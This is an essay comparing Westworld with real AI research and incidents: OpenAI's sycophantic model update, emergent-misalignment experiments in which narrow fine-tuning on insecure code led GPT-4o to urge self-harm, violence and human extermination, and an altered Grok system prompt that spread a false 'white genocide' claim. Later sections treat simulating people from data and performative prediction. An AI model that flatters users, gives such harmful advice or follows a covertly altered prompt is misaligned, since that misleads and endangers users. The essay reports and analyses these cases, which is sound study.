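Ford meant the reveries to make guests fall in love with the hosts, and OpenAI's new signal similarly rewarded whatever users gave a thumbs-up, so asking customers whether they liked the result was a bad way to find the problem in both cases. Neither change got much of an announcement. OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle and didn't tell users about it in advance.

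But OpenAI could undo its update in a way the park couldn't. A language model is a file of numbers that doesn't change while people talk to it, so OpenAI restored the old model by putting the old file back. Walter and Peter had gone on accumulating experience in the same heads. The label "side effect" is also open to question. If OpenAI's main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, then some tendency to flatter was presumably there all along, and the update partly released it. I would still call the shift mostly a side effect. OpenAI's account supports that label better than it supports the release of an existing tendency, since it traces the shift to rewards that the update introduced.

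It is also OpenAI's account of its own mistake. OpenAI admits a good deal in it but gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can't check how serious the failure was.

### Released ability: emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that they later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of examples, 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. Then they asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming. Its answers included advice to users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment.

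Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment but still made sense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how widespread the effect was.

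*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that did not produce the effect. One used fine-tuning on secure code, and the other used the same insecure code with prompts that presented it as teaching material. So insecure code alone wasn't enough. One explanation is that a model trained on bad code, with no innocent reason for it, becomes more like the sort of character who would write it, and that this character was available in the model from the start. If so, the fine-tuning released an existing ability, or at least an existing tendency.

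Nadaf tested that explanation on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on bad examples. The model represents each piece of text internally as a list of 5,120 numbers. It read the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the replies were identical, any difference in the numbers had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, and the main directions of difference overlapped 657 times more than random directions would.

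Next, Nadaf fine-tuned the model while blocking those directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Three attempts to edit the tendency out afterward failed. Blocking it during training worked, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Bernard similarly told Maeve that he couldn't remove her memories without destroying her.

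This is strong evidence, but it comes from one researcher and covers only one fairly small model. It also doesn't reproduce the original study's striking contrast between insecure and educational code. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' code, the insecure version gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning how badly it would answer particular questions afterward, which fits the idea that the tendency is already there. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, calls the effect considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent cure depended on the length of the responses in the training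 data. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The apparent cure is worrying for anyone in Theresa's position, who could mistake it for a real one.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers eight models and thirteen training sets, with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its earlier version and left out questions too close to the training material. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could misbehave in different ways. The researchers regard the cause as contested, so the "released ability" label is a hypothesis here, though I think it is better supported than it was in 2025.

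The comparison with the hosts fails because what gets released is different. Walter remembers being shot, and he goes after the hosts who shot him. The reckless character in a language model is a pattern that probably comes from text other people wrote. It has no history with anyone and nothing to avenge. Unlike Delos, the researchers were also looking for problems and had an untouched copy of each model to compare with.

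### Concealed change: Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, it brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that one of them was a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics.

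xAI's explanation was that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user types anything. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted the company as saying that this process "was circumvented in this incident." It promised extra checks on employees. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, and Grok's prompts have since gone up on GitHub, where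 anyone can read them.

If xAI's account is right, this fits the definition of a concealed change. But it is the least informative of the three cases, because almost everything known about the cause comes from a few sentences by the company, which don't include the number of affected replies or the name of the person who made the change. It is also convenient for a company to call an embarrassing change "unauthorized", and outsiders have no way to check that claim. Delos, for example, could have accurately described Theresa's modifications to Clementine as unauthorized.

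Whoever changed the prompt was also much worse at this than Ford. The instruction was readable text that made Grok say the same strange thing to people all over X, and xAI could undo the change by deleting it. Ford's gestures were charming, and Bernard complimented him on them.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent the next scandal. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok began using the name in July 2025 and that xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. This sounds more like a side effect of an instruction than something deliberate, though it again happened through the system prompt.

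### Accident or inside job?

The staff's first guess, that the faults were a side effect of the reveries, was reasonable. The faults followed the update and appeared in hosts that had received it, and the park had gone more than thirty years without a critical failure. A bug in the new code could explain the faults, so the staff had no need to suspect a conspiracy.

Peter's interview should have changed the staff's minds. Bernard recognized fragments of earlier roles, which was evidence that the update was releasing something already stored in the hosts. The staff should then have treated the reveries as having released an ability, and asked what else was stored in the hosts they were about to send back, starting with Dolores, the oldest one in the park. Instead they retired the two that had misbehaved most visibly, as if only those two were faulty.

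Ford hid the reveries in someone else's update, and when Bernard confronts him in the first episode, he calls it a mistake and asks for a little indulgence. He had good reason to know what the reveries could do, since Arnold's version had come before Dolores solved the maze. According to Digital Trends, Arnold failed at the time to convince Ford that the hosts were conscious. In the finale, Ford tells Bernard that he came to see he had been wrong, and that suffering has led the hosts to their awakenings. Given that belief, he was doing more than improving the hosts' body language when he gave them access to their worst memories.

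There is some reason to believe Ford, at least about the first faults. Theresa came close to undoing everything because a sheriff froze in front of two guests. Ford gained nothing from that, nor from Walter and the milk. He probably meant the memories to return but didn't foresee how untidy this would be, so even he would have seen some of the early faults as side effects.

Ford planned the larger pattern, though, and this changes what kind of story the first season is. After the premiere, TV Fanatic wrote that "The park is playing with things they don't understand." That reading makes the season a story about an accident, much like Crichton's film, and it fits the first nine episodes well. In the finale, the storage level is empty and hosts walk out of the trees on cue, while Ford announces a story with a villain named Wyatt and a killing done by choice. The staff still don't understand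 the hosts, but that is no longer the main reason people die. Anyone who reads season one as a warning about AI systems that surprise their makers has to account for Ford, the chief maker, having expected what happened.

Ford changed what counted as a human in the hosts' code, wrote Maeve an escape and assembled an army from cold storage, which suggests he wanted the hosts to revolt. He would say he only gave them a choice, and perhaps Dolores could have put the gun down. Fetchland reads him more bleakly, as someone who thinks an AI's creator has succeeded only once the AI can kill.

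Part of the accident story still holds. If Bernard is telling Maeve the truth, hosts had occasionally been waking up for years before the update. He accuses Ford of resetting them whenever they showed signs of consciousness. If he is right, someone was covering up a released ability long before anyone used it. As far as one can tell, the board never heard about any of these cases.

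## Guest data and the claim that a human is a short program

Delos was secretly studying its guests. In "Reunion," the second episode of season two, a young William persuades his father-in-law, James Delos, to invest in the park. CinemaBlend's *Westworld Just Explained A Lot About How William Turned Into The Man In Black* credits William with the parks' true purpose, data mining. TV Guide's *Westworld: The James Delos Scenes May Hint That Ford Will Return* argues that even high admission fees could not cover the cost of running the park, which is another reason to suspect such a purpose.

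### What Delos collects

Delos logs what guests do in the park, collects their DNA, and scans their brains through their cowboy hats. The Ringer's *Character Study* (2018) reports the hat scans with amusement. Inverse's *How 'Westworld' Season 2's Big Twist Can Be Explained With MRI Technology* compares the hats to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps brain activity from outside the skull. The comparison makes the hats seem more plausible than they are. An fMRI scanner weighs several tons, tracks blood flow rather than thoughts, and needs its subject to lie still, while guests wear the hats as they move around the park.

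Michelsen's *Violence at the Frontiers of Contemporary Culture Industries* quotes Bernard's explanation of the hosts' role from the seventh episode of season two: "The guests are the variables, and the hosts are the controls." An experimenter who wants to compare people has to put them in the same situation. The hosts' loops, which keep the story running, also do this for Delos. Thousands of guests see Dolores drop the same can of milk, so any difference in what happens next comes mostly from the guest. Guests don't know that anyone is watching, so according to Bernard they show their true selves.

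Michelsen compares this to Shoshana Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data on people's behavior and sell predictions based on it. The comparison fits the secrecy and the lack of consent. But an advertiser makes money by guessing slightly better than chance across millions of people, so a wrong guess about any one of them hardly matters. Delos wants to copy individuals so they can live forever in host bodies, which requires predicting each person correctly in every situation they might meet.

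By season two the Forge holds records of four million guests, according to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *WESTWORLD Review* (2018) and Westworld Wiki's *The Passenger*. The Daily Dot describes the Forge as a bigger version of the Cradle, where Delos keeps its host data. Charlotte Hale admits to Elsie that Delos was watching its employees too.

Ford hands William his own card, which Rappler describes as a complete record of his personality, memories and cognition. It puts him in category 47B, a persecutory type. His wife, Juliet, finds the card hidden in a copy of *Slaughterhouse-Five* and opens it on the night she kills herself. She has just heard William, who thinks she is asleep, confess that he only pretended to be the kind and faithful husband she married. She had suspected this for years, and the card confirms it.

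### The copies of James Delos

James Delos was dying when the project began, and he became its first subject. "The Riddle of the Sphinx," the fourth episode of season two, shows three copies of him, each in a host body and living in the same sealed apartment with a record player and an exercise bike.

The engineers test a copy's fidelity, meaning how closely it behaves like the original. William chats with the copy of James, then hands it a script of the conversation they have just had. If the copy's words match James's lines in the script, it passes that part of the test, and the engineers keep watching to see how long it stays stable.

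The first copy spills the cream when he pours it into his coffee, which he and the audience both take for a symptom of his illness. The second pours with only a slight shake and takes the news that he is a copy rather well. He seems pleased that William is putting his money to good use. Then he learns that his wife has died, asks to leave and says he wants "fresh aid." William tells him he needs more observation and walks out. James freezes. A technician notes that this copy reached day 7 and burns the room with James still in it.

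The third copy of James pours perfectly. William, now an old man, tells it that the engineers have brought James back 149 times and that this attempt has lasted 35 days. Every copy reaches what William calls a cognitive plateau. It is stable for a while, then its mind starts to reject either reality or itself. William has begun to doubt that anyone should live forever. He leaves this copy running so the engineers can learn from its breakdown. When Elsie and Bernard open the room later, they find a dead technician and the copy cutting itself.

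The copies of James get better at physical tasks such as pouring cream, but they don't become much more like him. Engineers can fix motor control and conversation because both are easy to check, but a copy can pass both checks and still collapse later. The script is also an odd standard, because a copy does well by repeating one conversation word for word, which the real James might not have managed.

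In the opening scene of the season finale, "The Passenger," Dolores runs a fidelity test on a host version of Arnold. She finds him very nearly the man she remembers, but worries that small differences grow into large ones over time. She then decides to change him to make him more stable, which makes him Bernard. He lasts because she stops trying to make him an exact copy. This undermines TV Guide's suspicion that Ford had solved the problem of copies of people breaking down, which was based on Bernard being a copy of Arnold who doesn't break down.

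### The verdict in "The Passenger"

Later in the finale, Dolores and Bernard enter a simulation inside the Forge. The system that runs it appears to them as Logan, James's dead son, and explains that it built 18 million versions of James before one reproduced his decisions in the park. That version failed too, once it was in a host body. The number is presumably so much higher than William's 149 because these versions ran in simulation.

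The system looked for the reasons behind people's choices and concluded that people don't really choose. In every version, James ended up at the same moment outside his house, turning away his son, who had come to beg for help and died of an overdose months later. Bernard asks whether this means humans can't change. The system answers that the best they can do is live according to their code. It says the copies failed because they were too complicated, and shows him James's complete code, which fits in a thin book.

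Giacaglia's *Making Things Think* quotes the system in this scene as calling a human "just a brief algorithm" of 10,247 lines, deceptively simple and quite predictable once known. Inverse and Rappler give the same number. Cinema St. Louis gives about 15,000, which looks like an error. Recaps also disagree on whose code it is. Rappler attaches the number to James, while 411Mania applies it to everyone and points out that Windows 10 has about fifty million lines. All four million guests are unlikely to have code of exactly the same length, so the figure probably describes James or a typical person.

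Spelled out, the system's argument runs like this:

1. A short program reproduces a person's behavior.
2. The program is fixed.
3. So people cannot change.
4. So people are not free.

The claim's best evidence is the search, but it is weaker than it sounds. If James's record held only 24 yes-or-no decisions and every copy tossed a coin for each, one of the 18 million copies would probably match the whole record by luck, because there are only about 17 million ways to answer 24 such questions. James must have made far more decisions than that, and the copies weren't tossing coins. Still, anyone who tries 18 million versions and keeps the one that fits should test it on something new before trusting it. Delos tested its chosen copy by putting it in a body, and the copy failed.

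Statisticians call this problem overfitting. A model with enough adjustable parts can match every detail of its data, including the random ones, and then predict the next case worse than a simpler model would. This makes sense of the remark that the copies were too complicated, but it doesn't show that people are simple. A straight line may predict house prices better than an elaborate curve fitted to twenty sales, even though the housing market is complicated.

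### Memories and shared machinery

A program that behaves like James has to include the facts that he has a son called Logan and that Logan has let him down before. These are memories, not rules for making decisions, but the rules can't produce behavior recognizable as James's without them. The rule "Refuse to help people who keep disappointing you" fits on one line, but the list of who has disappointed James, and how, could be much longer. William's card has separate entries for memories and cognition, so Delos seems to distinguish the two.

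The program also relies on everything James shares with other people. His copies speak English, ride a bicycle and get the point of a joke, and 10,247 lines could encode only a small part of any of these abilities. The host body presumably supplies them, as it does for Teddy and Dolores. In the same way, a recipe can include the four-word instruction "make a white sauce" because the cook already knows how, but it would have to be much longer for somebody who had never seen a stove.

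Computer scientists make this point precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. That length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for very long programs, but it could matter more than anything else for one of 10,247 lines, because a language designed for describing people could have most of human nature built in. The system in the Forge had four million people to learn from and could have developed such a language. So the thin book is best understood as what you would have to add to a generic human to get James.

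High Scalability's *In Defense of Humanity* objects to the data instead. It argues that the androids saw guests only while the guests were playing a game, and that a program fitted to a game produces a game character. Human behavior also depends on interactions, so a change in surroundings can produce behavior that no earlier observation would have revealed. William, for example, was gentle at home and murderous in the park, so a model built from either half of his life would have been badly wrong about the other.

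The objection goes too far in concluding that prediction is futile, and the same post concedes that people's daily movements follow regular routines. It also underestimates what the guests' hats recorded. James's rejection of Logan happened outside the park, yet the system can replay it from James's memory, so Delos evidently captured more than what its guests did on holiday. At most, this shows that Delos had better data than High Scalability assumed. The data still came only from people who could spend $40,000 a day at the park.

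### The number in bits

The show doesn't give a line length. At 40 characters per line, a reasonable guess for ordinary code, 10,247 lines come to about 410,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. At one byte per character, that is 410 kilobytes, or 3.3 million bits.

The library's four million books would then take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. The Forge, however, is an underground server hall with liquid cooling. Running millions of simulations would account for some of the hardware, but the memories must be stored somewhere too.

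The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of a person's memories in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He used experiments on tasks such as reading and recognizing pictures to work out how many bits per second people take in and keep, then added these up over a lifetime. The total was about a billion bits, some 300 times as much as the program holds. Each of the program's 10,247 lines would have to be about 12,000 characters long to hold that much. At a billion bits each, the memories of four million guests would need around 500 terabytes.

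*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that people's actions carry about 10 bits of information per second across a wide range of tasks. A fast typist, for example, hits around ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. At that rate, a person's behavior would add up to 3.3 million bits in just under four days.

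Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second can't refute the system's claim, because a short program can produce a long output. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so the program's length doesn't limit it to covering four days of James's life. People also pass on information that they get from their surroundings. When a typist copies out a letter, nearly all of the 10 bits per second come from the letter, and a program for copying letters can be very short.

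Landauer's figure is a stronger objection, but only to the version of the claim that counts James's memories as part of the program. If his estimate is anywhere near right, 410 kilobytes can't hold both James's rules and his memories. The estimate is rough, and any two people share many memories, so some of James's could be stored in the shared machinery. Even so, for the claim to hold, the system would have to be counting only the rules peculiar to James and storing his memories elsewhere.

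In that form the number isn't very insulting, because 3.3 million bits is a lot of detail about what makes one person different from everyone else. Giving every person alive a different label takes only 33 bits. A common personality questionnaire has 44 questions with five possible answers each, so a completed one carries at most about 102 bits.

### Attempts to simulate real people

Researchers have tried to build something like the thin book. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer questions as the person interviewed would. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, roughly a tenth the length of James's code.

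The participants also answered the questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behavior, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%. Simulations given only a person's demographic details, such as age, race and political views, scored about 71% on the same scale, 14 points lower than those based on two hours of conversation.

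Dividing a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency measures fidelity better than William's test does. A perfect copy of someone who changes one answer in five should also change about one answer in five. William wanted James to follow the script, but a copy that always did so would be more consistent than a real person.

The transcript is short only because GPT-4o supplies the rest of the information needed to imitate a person. Its training already covered English, American politics and what people in a given job tend to complain about. The model is many times larger than any transcript, as one would expect if most of the information needed is common to everyone.

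*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, concentrates on that common part. They took Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted a person's next choice in an experiment from what they had done so far. It beat specialized psychological models in almost every experiment when tested on people whose data it had not been trained on. On average, it assigned about 14% more probability than those models did to the choice a person actually made.

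Critics replied that predicting choices isn't the same as working like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed or changed the instructions for some of the tasks. People would then have behaved differently, but Centaur often kept predicting the original answers, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the data instead of the tasks. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less to a company that only wants correct predictions, unless it needs them for situations that the training data didn't cover, like the one in which James's copies broke down.

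The results that least support the short-program claim come from work on "digital twins," language models that imitate particular people. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the participants' answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match in how people differ from one another and 0 would be no relation.

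Both figures can be true because people mostly agree with each other. If nearly everyone dislikes a certain kind of advertisement, a model that predicts dislike for everyone will be right nearly every time without capturing anything specific to one person. The study supports this, since simple demographic profiles were just as accurate as the detailed twins. The personal data improved the correlation, but not enough to make the twins good likenesses. That is a problem for anyone who wants to copy James, because what makes him James is how he differs from the typical guest.

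These scores come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. The scores are mostly for predicting survey answers and small choices in experiments. No one has shown that a simulation can predict whether a given man will turn away his son, and forecasting how a whole life will go is harder.

### Fixed code and changing people

Even if the short program exists, a person might change while the program stays the same, because a program can respond to what it has stored. A chess program that learns from its losses plays better over time with the same code. If James's code includes a way of learning from regret, he could treat a second son differently under the same code, so the claim that he lives by his code doesn't settle how he will act.

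The system infers that James's character is fixed because every simulated version of him reaches the scene with Logan and refuses him. At most, this shows that James would reliably have refused on that day, with that history, but not what he would have done ten years later, after burying his son. One simulated James says that love for his son is his primary drive. The system can show that his actions contradicted this, but that leaves open whether he could have come to live up to it.

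The finale also has a character who changes, Lee Sizemore. He starts the series as a vain and rather cowardly writer, but in "The Passenger" he draws the security team's fire so that Maeve and her friends can escape, while delivering the speech he once wrote for Hector. A reader commenting on DeLucci's recap for Tor.com, *Westworld Season 2 Finale, “The Passenger”* (2018), offered him as proof that humans can change, then wondered whether he had only become the man he was always meant to be.

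The second thought shows what is wrong with the system's position. The system can attribute Sizemore's decision to stay and die to his code, but it could have done the same if he had run away. It can also explain William's thirty-year slide from the white hat to the black one this way. If a theory of character fits every possible outcome, no outcome is evidence for it. To be worth testing, the theory would have to rule something out, such as a man who has behaved selfishly in a thousand recorded scenes ever giving up his life for someone else.

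Real people do change, though usually by modest amounts. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) pooled 207 studies of therapy and similar interventions. Over an average of 24 weeks, people's scores on personality tests shifted by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Friends would notice a change of that size, and a fixed personality score would soon become inaccurate.

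The series is also inconsistent about who can change. When Bernard asks Dolores what she plans to do about the other hosts, she says that hosts were designed to learn and that she has changed her mind. She runs on code as much as James does, so if being made of code ruled out change, she could not have changed either.

### Predictable people and free ones

The last step, from predictable to unfree, is the weakest. If you leave your wallet with an honest friend, you can predict that the money will still be there when you come back. Your friend isn't less free for being reliable. She leaves the money there because she doesn't want to steal from you, and you can predict that because you know what she wants.

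Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if their actions have prior causes, build on cases like this. On their view, an action is free if it comes from the person's own wants and reasons in the right way, without force or compulsion. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed testing whether the process that led to an action would have responded to different reasons. Someone who stays indoors because of rain would have gone out if it were sunny, but someone with a severe phobia of open spaces might have stayed in either way, which makes them less free.

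This test could be applied to James, but the system in the Forge appears not to have tried it. It built many versions of him and put each through the same scene. To find out whether he was free, it should have kept one version and changed the scene. Logan might have brought a doctor's letter saying he had six months to live, or proof that he had been sober for a year. If James would have relented, he was responding to reasons, even if he weighed them badly. If nothing could have moved him, there would be some case for calling him unfree, at least toward his son.

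The Ringer reaches a similar judgment about William, whose sins it calls a matter of choice and not part of a game. William would prefer to be only executing his code, because then nobody could blame him for killing his daughter.

Other philosophers reject compatibilism. Peter van Inwagen, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), argued that if the past and the laws of nature settle everything we do, then none of it is up to us, since we control neither. Steven Novella, in *Westworld and Consciousness* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2016), leans partly this way. He thinks that brains follow the laws of physics but still make decisions, and that the feeling of choosing freely is an illusion the brain creates. He cites patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. When one hemisphere acts on a picture that only it has seen, the other invents a plausible reason for the action and believes it.

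These are real challenges to free will, but neither depends on the length of anyone's code. Van Inwagen's argument would still apply if James needed a trillion lines and no machine could predict him. A short program with a random number generator would be impossible to predict exactly, but the randomness wouldn't make it free. The figure of 10,247 lines therefore adds nothing to the case against human freedom, but it makes people feel small, which may be why the scene is effective.

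Being predictable can still be dangerous if someone else has the predictions. Before she wrecks the Forge, Dolores goes into its library and starts reading. The system tells Bernard that he arranged this himself, to give her a "competitive advantage" in the human world. Her future opponents may be fully free in the compatibilist sense and still be at a disadvantage, like a poker player who chooses every bet freely but loses to someone who can see the cards.

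## How Rehoboam's forecasts steer the lives they describe

The words "competitive advantage" come up again in "Parce Domine," the first episode of season three. Dolores tracks down Gerry, a wealthy man who kept some of the technology company Incite's secrets when he retired, and takes them from him. Refinery29 quotes her as saying that she is the last of her kind for now and needs such an advantage. The Forge covered only park guests, but Incite has a file on everyone in the world, and other people already use those files to make decisions.

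### The machine in the lobby

The files sit in Rehoboam, a huge black sphere at Incite's headquarters in Los Angeles. Dolores says it takes in data such as purchases, job searches, doctor visits, romantic choices, calls and texts. Rehoboam uses this data to build a model of each person. Bundel explains in *Caleb & Dolores' Connection On 'Westworld' Isn't What Fans Expected* that the models are used both to predict people's lives and to keep them on the predicted track. Zarmsky points out in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* that Incite is also the mobile carrier on one character's phone, which would be a convenient way to collect the data.

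Some of this can be done without a supercomputer. HBO held an Incite event at the CES technology fair in 2020, where supposed employees recited details about the guests' work, followers and children. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* quotes a Deadline reporter who found it creepy but thought the employees could have learned everything they knew about the reporter from a simple Google search.

Liam Dempsey Jr., the public head of Incite, tells Dolores that his father sketched Rehoboam in a weekend, spent 15 years building it, and hoped to improve the world by charting "a course for every single person." He also admits that he is a figurehead with access only to the outer layers, and that nobody except the original architect knows what the system is doing. The fifth episode, "Genre," shows instead that Engerraund Serac and his brother designed the machine to prevent catastrophes like the nuclear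 attack that destroyed Paris. Liam's father supplied Incite's data and was more interested in the money. Serac later killed him, and still directs the machine. Although Incite owns Rehoboam, its chief executive could not correct it or find out what it was doing to his customers.

Nolan told Insider that Rehoboam's name is an homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel, in which a corporation keeps an AI called Shalmaneser, also the name of an Assyrian king, in its lobby. Nolan denied any biblical reference, but Dan Selcke, in *Westworld: Why is Incite's supercomputer called 'Rehoboam'?*, doesn't believe him, because the earlier builds were called Saul, David and Solomon, and the biblical Rehoboam was Solomon's son. Selcke thinks Brunner's book inspired the machine and the Bible supplied the name, which seems the most likely explanation. The biblical name also suits the plot,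 since King Rehoboam ruled so harshly that the northern tribes rebelled.

Nolan described putting Rehoboam in the lobby as good public relations, since schoolchildren can walk around the sphere and see that there is nothing to be afraid of, while only a handful of people might understand what it does.

### Caleb's file

In "Parce Domine," Caleb wants something better than construction work, but the company he applies to turns him down. He asks the recruiter on the phone how he could improve his chances next time, but the recruiter turns out to be an automated voice and he gets no answer (Zinner, 2026, *Rehoboam by Accident*). Caleb has told a program for veterans, which imitates his dead friend Francis, that people call the system a meritocracy that picks the right people for the right jobs. To earn extra money, he uses Rico, an app that assigns crimes the way a ride-hailing app assigns passengers.

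Two episodes later, in "The Absence of Field," Caleb helps Dolores after Incite's security team wounds her, and men from the Rico app kidnap him. Dolores asks Martin Connells, her double of Incite's head of security, to check on him. Connells reports that Incite has just lowered its estimate of Caleb's life expectancy considerably. Late in the season, Caleb learns that Rico has been using him to round up people the system can't predict. If the app belongs to the system, as this suggests, the system may have lowered its estimate of his survival because of a danger it had helped create.

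Dolores rescues Caleb and takes him to a diner. According to The Ringer (2020), she orders the meal he always has there, down to the number of cherries in his strawberry shake. He knows companies collect data on everybody and doesn't much care. Then she shows him a transcript of what he said to a waitress in that diner when he was eight, on the day his mother abandoned him there.

Dolores then takes Caleb to a pier and tells him that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself there, in 10 to 12 years according to The Ringer and Den of Geek, or in 10 according to Bundel. His file includes the lines "Marriage not recommended. Children not approved." The forecast also limits what Dolores calls "who they'll let you become." Employers consult it and won't invest in a man they expect to die, so the only work open to him is manual labor or carrying a gun.

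This changes the meaning of the phone call in the first episode. Caleb wanted to know what was wrong with his interview, and probably nothing was. Practicing his answers would not have helped, and he couldn't dispute a forecast he didn't know about.

The evidence in Caleb's file is also less independent of Rehoboam than it looks. Den of Geek thinks the data is enough to support the forecast, because Caleb is an unmarried veteran who probably has post-traumatic stress disorder and often visits the pier. But the file also includes a recommendation against his marrying. If that recommendation has had any effect, the forecast is based partly on Rehoboam's own influence. The same problem applies to Caleb's poor job prospects.

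The series never tests Rehoboam's prediction about Caleb. When he joins Dolores, he says he is a dead man either way, but "I get to decide who I wanna be," in the dialogue collected on IMDb's *Westworld (TV Series)*. By the start of season four, Rehoboam is gone and he has a wife and a daughter. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it applied to a world in which Rehoboam kept running and employers kept reading his file.

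### Forecasting, steering and compulsion

Rehoboam's forecasts steer a person only when somebody uses them to change that person's options, information or impulses. Connells does not change Caleb's life just by looking up his life expectancy. Employers do most of the steering in Caleb's case, though each may believe they are making an ordinary hiring decision.

Compulsion leaves a person with no options that matter. Caleb has a Drip, an implant that adjusts hormone levels and adrenal rate. He keeps it switched off, but his kidnappers take control of it and push him close to cardiac arrest. Nothing he believes or wants can change what it does to him. The same is true for the people Serac detains because Rehoboam can't predict them.

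Steering can become compulsion. Caleb can apply elsewhere after one rejection, but doing so is pointless if every employer reads the same file. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the related idea of performative power, which is roughly how far the owner of a predictive system can change what happens to the people in it. Rehoboam has far more of this power than a small firm with a bad hiring model, even if its forecasts are no better.

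Caleb's file matters because employers act on it, and they could have acted differently. If his life had been fixed whatever anyone did, Incite would have had no need to steer it. Reviewers nevertheless tended to describe the season as a story about determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, and Selcke concludes that people in this world have no free will.

### How a harmful forecast can come true

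*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem mathematically. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it judges that they are likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning a stable pattern of people and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution that changes with the model, written D(θ), where θ (theta) stands for the settings of the model in use. D(θ) is the pattern of cases that appears once people act on that model's predictions.

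"Performative Prediction" defines a model with settings θ as performatively stable if no other settings θ′ would give a lower average error on cases drawn from D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using the model. An engineer who collected fresh data and retrained a stable model would get the same model back.

Suppose that a man has a 10% risk of ending up destitute if employers hire him and a 30% risk if they reject him. Employers reject anyone whose forecast risk is above 20%. The outcome then depends on the forecast:

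| Forecast risk | What employers do | Actual risk | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hire him | 10% | Yes |
| 15% | Hire him | 10% | No |
| 25% | Reject him | 30% | No |
| 30% | Reject him | 30% | Yes |

The forecasts of 10% and 30% are both stable, meaning that each comes true if it is issued. Among a thousand such men, a forecast of 10% leads to about 100 cases of destitution and a forecast of 30% to about 300. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find both systems accurate. The additional 200 men who become destitute under the higher forecast would not count as errors, so accuracy can't show that the forecast was harmless.

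Retraining wouldn't reveal the problem either, because once employers have rejected these men for years, all the new data confirms the figure of 30%. To find out, employers would have to hire some of the men at random despite the forecast and see how they do.

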